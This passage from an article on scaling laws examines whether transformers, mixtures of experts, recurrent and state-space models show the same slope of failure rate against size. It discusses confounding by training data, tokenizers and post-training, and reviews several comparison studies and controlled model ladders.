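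Even a perfect set of folds covers only designs like those in the sample. Cai and colleagues describe their families as a working grouping rather than a random sample of all possible families, and the architectures researchers have tested are not a random sample either. Predictions can fail outside the sampled conditions. Khandelwal and colleagues' law made its one large error when they took a model trained only on text and continued training it on a mixture that was four fifths images and sound. The model's text loss rose sharply and did not settle, although the law had predicted the other losses well.

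A more demanding test would follow the order in which architectures appeared. A researcher could fit the law to designs published before a certain date, anchor it to each later design with one small model, and predict the failure rates of that design's larger models. If those larger models don't yet exist, the researcher could publish the forecast before anyone trains them, much as Tian and colleagues finalized theirs before seeing the losses.

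## Separating architecture from data, training and size

When a slope taken from older architectures does not fit a new one, the new architecture is only one possible cause. Published model families also differ in their training corpus, tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), number of training tokens and post-training (the later stage that teaches a model to follow instructions). Comparing two families that differ in all these ways shows only the combined effect, and no statistical method can isolate the effect of architecture without models that vary one thing at a time.

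### Two architectures and two corpora

To separate two causes, researchers can cross them. In this constructed example, they train architectures X and Y on each of two corpora and measure the slope of the failure rate:

| | Corpus 1 | Corpus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture X | −0.30 | −0.22 |
| Architecture Y | −0.29 | −0.21 |

Suppose that switching from architecture X to Y raises the slope of log failure rate against log model size by 0.01, and switching from corpus 1 to corpus 2 raises it by 0.08. If the only published models are X trained on corpus 1, with a slope of −0.30, and Y trained on corpus 2, with a slope of −0.21, the architectures appear to differ by 0.09, although architecture accounts for only 0.01 of that. Over a hundredfold increase in size, a slope difference of 0.09 changes the ratio of the two models' failure rates by a factor of 1.5, while a difference of 0.01 changes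 it by about 5%.

Confounding can also hide a real difference. If Y had slopes of −0.38 on corpus 1 and −0.30 on corpus 2, it would be steeper than X by 0.08 on either corpus. But both published models would have a slope of −0.30. If the measurements were precise enough, the models would pass an equivalence test, and a reader would wrongly conclude that the two designs scale alike.

A third set of models, with X trained on corpus 2, would help separate architecture from data. Its slope, say −0.22, could be compared directly with Y's −0.21. Measuring more sizes or using more test items would only make the two published slopes more precise. Adding more model families would help only if their corpora were unrelated to their architectures, but newer architectures are often trained on newer data.

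The number of training tokens can distort a slope even when the corpus is the same. Suppose that every architecture follows the law

f = A · N^(−0.20) · D^(−0.10)

where D is the number of training tokens. A developer who trains every size on the same amount of text gets a slope of −0.20 against parameter count. One who increases the text in proportion to the parameters gets −0.30.

### Total and active parameters

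The measure of size can create a difference in slope too. Developers often make their larger mixtures of experts sparser, so the active parameter count grows more slowly than the total. Suppose that it grows as the total to the power 0.8, and that the failure rate has a slope of −0.28 against active parameters. Then

f ∝ (N_active)^(−0.28) ∝ (N_total)^(−0.28 × 0.8) = (N_total)^(−0.224)

In this hypothetical case, a mixture with 10 billion parameters might activate 2 billion of them, and one with 1 trillion would activate about 80 billion. The line for a dense transformer with a slope of −0.28 would be parallel to the mixture's line when plotted against active parameters, but steeper when plotted against total parameters. If every mixture activated the same share of its parameters, switching between active and total counts would change only the intercept.

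The total parameter count of a mixture-of-experts model limits how much it can store, while the active parameter count determines most of the computation per token. Researchers comparing such a model with a dense one should therefore report the slope of the failure rate against both counts.

### Loss on one text against loss on another

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, came close to the crossed design but studied a different relationship. They trained Llama, a transformer, and Mamba, a state-space model, on three corpora (FineWeb-Edu, C4 and a version of the Pile without copyrighted text) and with two tokenizers. They trained nine sizes of each architecture, up to about 420 million parameters. With published GPT, Llama and Mamba models added, they had more than 6,000 checkpoints (states of a model saved at different points in training).

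For each checkpoint they plotted the loss on one set of text against the loss on another. One plot compared validation text with ten multiple-choice benchmarks, on which they measured the loss on the correct answer. The points followed a shifted power law:

L_y = K · (L_x − E_x)^κ + E_y

where L_x and L_y are the two losses, E_x and E_y are their floors, and K and κ are fitted constants. They could not afford to train every combination of architecture, corpus and tokenizer, so they changed one factor at a time and compared models that matched on the other two:

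| What changed | Effect on the curve |
|---|---|
| Training corpus | Substantial, except between the Pile and a copy without duplicates |
| Tokenizer | Moderate, even when only the marking of the start and end of a text changed |
| Architecture | Slight |
| Model size, context length, optimizer settings | Negligible |

This is good evidence that the corpus affects how one loss translates into another more than the choice between attention and a state-space layer does. It also suggests that comparisons between published model families largely measure differences in data.

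However, the result doesn't settle whether failure rates have the same slope against size. Two architectures can lie on the same curve but move along it at different rates as they grow. Suppose two architectures share a curve with κ = 1, and their reducible validation losses fall as N^(−0.30) and N^(−0.20). A tenfold increase in size then halves the first architecture's reducible test loss but cuts the second's by only 37%. Changing model size didn't shift the curve in this study; larger models sat further along it. Mayilvahanan and colleagues accept that architecture affects how loss falls with compute, and recommend choosing an architecture on that basis.

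Loss on the correct answer also differs from failure rate. On two of the benchmarks, ARC-Challenge and OpenBookQA, Mamba's loss followed the power law closely, but Mamba never beat random guessing.

The study is most useful for the argument that a shared loss exponent implies a shared failure slope, which assumes that the link between training loss and task failure is the same in every architecture. The study found that the first part of this link, from general loss to loss on the correct answers, was nearly the same for Llama and Mamba, but the researchers did not set a margin for how close the two had to be. With a loss exponent of 0.30, a difference of 0.1 in κ would change the slope of the test loss by 0.03, which might be hard to see on a plot.

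### Hallucination in transformers, recurrent models and hybrids

In *Do Robot Snakes Dream like Electric Sheep?*, Huang, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2024) compared how often published transformers, recurrent models and hybrids hallucinate, or produce false or unsupported statements. The models ranged from under 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Some of the 20 tasks test factuality (giving true answers), and others test faithfulness (keeping to the text or instructions in the prompt).

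Over all the tasks, neither transformers nor the other designs hallucinated more often. The table shows the results by type of task for three pairs of similar size, before instruction tuning. Gemma 2 and Falcon are transformers, RecurrentGemma is a hybrid and FalconMamba is a state-space model. Higher scores are better:

| Type of task | Gemma 2, 2B and 9B | RecurrentGemma, 2B and 9B | Falcon 7B | FalconMamba 7B |
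|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting hallucinations | 58, 66 | 53, 56 | 52 | 56 |
| Following instructions | 27, 24 | 33, 32 | 26 | 43 |
| Answering questions from memory | 30, 39 | 27, 37 | 33 | 40 |
| Reading comprehension | 33, 40 | 31, 37 | 29 | 24 |
| Summarizing | 16, 21 | 18, 23 | 21 | 24 |
| Checking facts | 40, 62 | 43, 51 | 47 | 62 |

In all three pairs, the model with recurrent layers did better at following instructions and summarizing, and worse at reading comprehension. On the other types of task, which model did better depended on the pair. For example, FalconMamba answered more questions from memory than Falcon, while RecurrentGemma answered fewer than Gemma 2. If architecture were the main cause, the results should be more consistent across pairs.

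The largest gaps were on two tasks. PopQA tests recall of little-known facts, and FalconMamba answered 0.7% of its questions correctly, compared with 17.5% for Falcon. In MemoTrap, the model is told to give a well-known proverb an unusual ending and fails if it repeats the familiar one. FalconMamba scored 59 and Falcon 39. Huang and colleagues suggest that recurrent models memorize less and rely more on the prompt. That fits both results, but FalconMamba answers other questions from memory well, so its near-zero score on PopQA is odd. PopQA is scored by exact match, so the format of the answers may explain part of the gap.

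Training data could explain these two gaps as well. The recurrent models Mamba and RWKV and the transformer Pythia were each trained on about 300 billion tokens, while the other models were trained on more than 1 trillion. Among these three, the contrast between architectures did not appear on either task. Huang and colleagues think the contrast emerges only with enough data, but it would also be absent here if it came from the newer families' training rather than from their layers.

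The same study bears on slopes, because it tested both Gemma 2 and RecurrentGemma at 2 and 9 billion parameters. If we treat 100 minus the average score as a failure rate and use the sizes in the models' names, the slopes between those two sizes are:

| | Gemma 2 | RecurrentGemma |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | −0.13 | −0.12 |
| Faithfulness | −0.05 | −0.01 |

These slopes match the study's wider finding that larger models are more factual in every architecture, while faithfulness improves with size mainly in transformers. Mamba's faithfulness stopped improving at about 130 million parameters, but Pythia's kept rising into the billions. Whether two architectures share a slope may therefore depend on the kind of hallucination. The slopes in the table are only suggestive, though, because they rest on two sizes per family and the training recipes differ.

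The study's own measure of the benefit of scale divides the gain in score by the proportional increase in parameters, which makes families hard to compare. A family that gains 5 points with each tenfold increase in parameters would get 1.5 on this measure if its larger model were twice the size of its smaller one, but only 0.6 if it were ten times the size. Families with widely spaced model sizes therefore seem to benefit less from scale.

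Huang and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. They replaced a quarter or half of its attention layers with Mamba layers and trained the new layers on a public corpus. For comparison, they reset the same share of attention layers to random values and trained those on the same text. Then they gave every version the same instruction tuning:

| Version | Faithfulness before and after tuning | Factuality before and after tuning |
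|---|---|---|
| 25% of attention layers reset | 31.4, 35.7 | 43.2, 44.0 |
| 25% replaced with Mamba | 35.7, 35.9 | 42.9, 42.5 |
| 50% of attention layers reset | 30.3, 34.8 | 39.0, 40.6 |
| 50% replaced with Mamba | 34.3, 34.5 | 39.1, 39.6 |

Before tuning, the versions with Mamba layers were about 4 points more faithful than the attention-only versions. Tuning raised the faithfulness of the attention-only versions and barely changed the others, leaving the two designs within 0.4 points of each other. The measured gap between architectures can therefore depend on whether the models have had post-training. The experiment used only one model size, so it cannot show whether tuning also changes the slope.

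### One model for each architecture

Iuliano, De Vito and Di Nucci (2026), in *When LLM Architectures Meet Smart Contract Vulnerability Detection*, repeated an earlier test of GPT-4 with other architectures. The task was to find security flaws in 142 smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain. They kept the prompts, contracts and scoring the same. These are the average rates over nine kinds of flaw:

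| Model | Architecture | Total parameters | Active parameters | Flaws missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Classed as a dense transformer | Not public | Not public | 10% | 36% |
| Gemma 3 | Dense transformer | 12B | 12B | 17% | 55% |
| Qwen 3.5 | Mixture of experts | 35B | 3B | 25% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Mixture of experts | 16B | 2.4B | 71% | 19% |
| RWKV-7 | Recurrent | 14B | 14B | 70% | 15% |

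GPT-4 and Gemma 3 both find most flaws and raise many false alarms, although Iuliano and colleagues estimate that the models differ in size by a factor of roughly 100. The researchers do not conclude that the pattern is independent of scale, because "two data points are insufficient to support any claims of scale-invariance." The two models' failure rates also differ. If GPT-4 is 100 times as large, the slope between the models is about −0.12 for missed flaws and −0.09 for false alarms, and differences in training data could fully account for both slopes.

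The two mixture-of-experts models share a broad architecture, but DeepSeek-V2-Lite missed nearly three times as many flaws as Qwen 3.5. For size alone to explain this difference, the failure slope would have to be −4.7 against active parameters or −1.3 against total parameters, both far steeper than any in the studies of language model families. Data, routing and tuning are more likely explanations.

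Iuliano and colleagues state that their design does not isolate architecture. Yet they later call RWKV-7 a "structural control" and attribute the flaws it missed mainly to its lack of attention. The evidence for this is weak, since DeepSeek-V2-Lite has attention and missed just as many.

The researchers also tried two models with state-space layers, Bamba and Jamba 2, but both fell into repetitive loops and gave no usable answers. They left both models out of the results because the scoring could not handle the output. That is reasonable for measuring how well a model judges contracts, but for someone relying on the model, a missing answer is also a failure. Excluding such cases could make an architecture seem more reliable than it is.

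### Inverse scaling in four transformer families

*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* tested 31 models on 1,485 benchmark problems. On 115 of the problems, models with at most 10 billion parameters outperformed models with at least 70 billion by an average of 28 percentage points. The paper claims that this inverse scaling does not depend on architecture, but its evidence for that claim comes from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families, which are all transformers.

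These four families use essentially the same architecture, but each developer used its own data and training recipe. The architectures differ in details, such as how attention heads share stored information and whether some layers attend only to nearby tokens. The paper counts some Qwen models as mixtures of experts, but the five it lists (Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters) are all dense.

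Size and family are also confounded. The paper's text refers to 11 large models, but its list contains only four with at least 70 billion parameters, all Llama. The largest Qwen model has 32 billion, the largest Mistral 24 billion and the largest Gemma 9 billion. The main comparison is therefore between small models from many families and large models from one, so an unusual weakness in the large Llama models would look like an effect of size.

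The paper selected the 115 problems because the small models did better on them, which makes the agreement between families less impressive. Every Gemma model with a published size is in the small group, so Gemma's high accuracy on these problems partly follows from the selection.

The list also mixes two measures of size for mixture-of-experts models. It uses active parameters for Kimi K2 (32 billion) but total parameters for gpt-oss-20B (20 billion). Kimi K2 has about 1 trillion total parameters, which would put it in the large group as the only model from outside the Llama family.

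In one of the paper's experiments, changing only the prompt reversed the direction of scaling. When the researcher asked seven of the models for short answers, the larger models' accuracy on the inverse-scaling problems rose from 40% to 67%, while the smaller models' accuracy fell by about 3 points. On the grade-school mathematics problems, a 13-point advantage for small models became an 8-point advantage for large ones. The paper suggests that post-training rewarded long answers and that larger models learned to produce them more thoroughly. If so, families with different post-training could have different failure slopes even if their architectures were identical.

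### Controlled model ladders

A more direct way to isolate architecture is to train each design at several sizes under the same conditions, which researchers call a model ladder. Merrill and colleagues did this for a transformer, a recurrent network and a hybrid. *ArchSpace* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a public standard for such comparisons, which requires a new architecture and its baseline to use the same training data, tokenizer and validation text. Researchers train both at five compute budgets, from 10^18 to 10^20 operations, and fit a scaling law to the loss of each.

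ArchSpace measures a model's size by the training computation it uses per token. This largely avoids the choice between total and active parameters, because unused experts add nothing to the computation. However, researchers can't use this measure to see how failures change with memory use, which depends on total parameters.

The first two ladders compare the designs of Qwen3.5 and OLMo 3, using OLMo 3's data for both. For every layer with full attention, Qwen3.5 has three Gated DeltaNet layers, which are recurrent, while OLMo 3 has three layers that attend only to a limited stretch of recent text. The published Qwen3.5 models had the steepest slope for safety probes, but they were also trained on their own corpus. Training the same probes on the two ladders could help show whether the design made the slope steeper.

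Identical data and tokenizers are not enough for a fair comparison, because each design also needs suitable training settings. The most important are the learning rate and the batch size, which is the amount of text the model processes before each adjustment. Wang and colleagues offer three levels of tuning:

| Level | What the researcher searches for in the new design | Training runs over five budgets |
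|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the model size, amount of text and settings come from the baseline | 5 |
| 2 | The best model size at each budget | 20 to 30 |
| 3 | The best size, learning rate and batch size | 320 to 480 with a 4 × 4 grid of settings |

The level that needs the least compute favours the baseline, because it trains both designs with the baseline's best settings. That may be harmless for similar designs. According to the fitted laws, the best learning rates for the Qwen3.5 and OLMo 3 designs differ by only about 10% over the range of the ladder. But a design without attention could need quite different settings.

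Poor tuning can change the slope of the line as well as its height. For the Qwen3.5 design, the best learning rate falls by a factor of about 3.6 when computation per token and training text both grow tenfold. A researcher might find the best rate for a model with 100 million parameters and 2 billion training tokens, then keep it for a model ten times as large with ten times the text. The fitted law implies that the larger model's loss would then be about 0.02 too high, even with the right batch size. The smaller model's loss would be unaffected, so the design would seem to scale worse than it does. An error of 0.02 is a fifth of the difference in loss between the looped transformers that Schwethelm and colleagues compared.

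Wang and colleagues also compare runs only after the learning rate has finished its planned decay, because the ranking of two runs can reverse during the decay. Mayilvahanan and colleagues use checkpoints from the middle of training. This is a smaller problem for their purpose because they compare losses within the same checkpoint.

These controls narrow the range of model sizes. If model size and training text grow in equal proportion, a hundredfold increase in compute allows only a tenfold increase in parameters. Measuring failure rates on one model per compute budget, with the scatter of 0.05 in log10 failure rate assumed in the earlier power calculations, would give each slope a standard error of 0.063. The 90% interval for the difference between two slopes would extend about 0.15 on each side, so even identical measured slopes would fail an equivalence test with a margin of 0.10.

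Such small models also fail too often for many benchmarks to be informative, as Mamba's chance-level results show. Loss can be measured at any size, so ArchSpace fits its laws to loss. The fits have a typical error of about 0.25% over all the runs, but the form of the law matters at the smallest and largest budgets. When the researchers simply added separate terms for size and data, the errors were largest at those budgets, where they most distort extrapolations.

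In ArchSpace's second phase, researchers train each design at 1 billion parameters on about 160 billion tokens and test its capabilities on standard benchmarks. This gives failure rates under controlled conditions, but only at one size. The results can show which design fails less often at that size, but not which improves faster as models grow. Measuring a failure slope would require repeating this phase at several sizes, and the larger models would be the most expensive part of the study.
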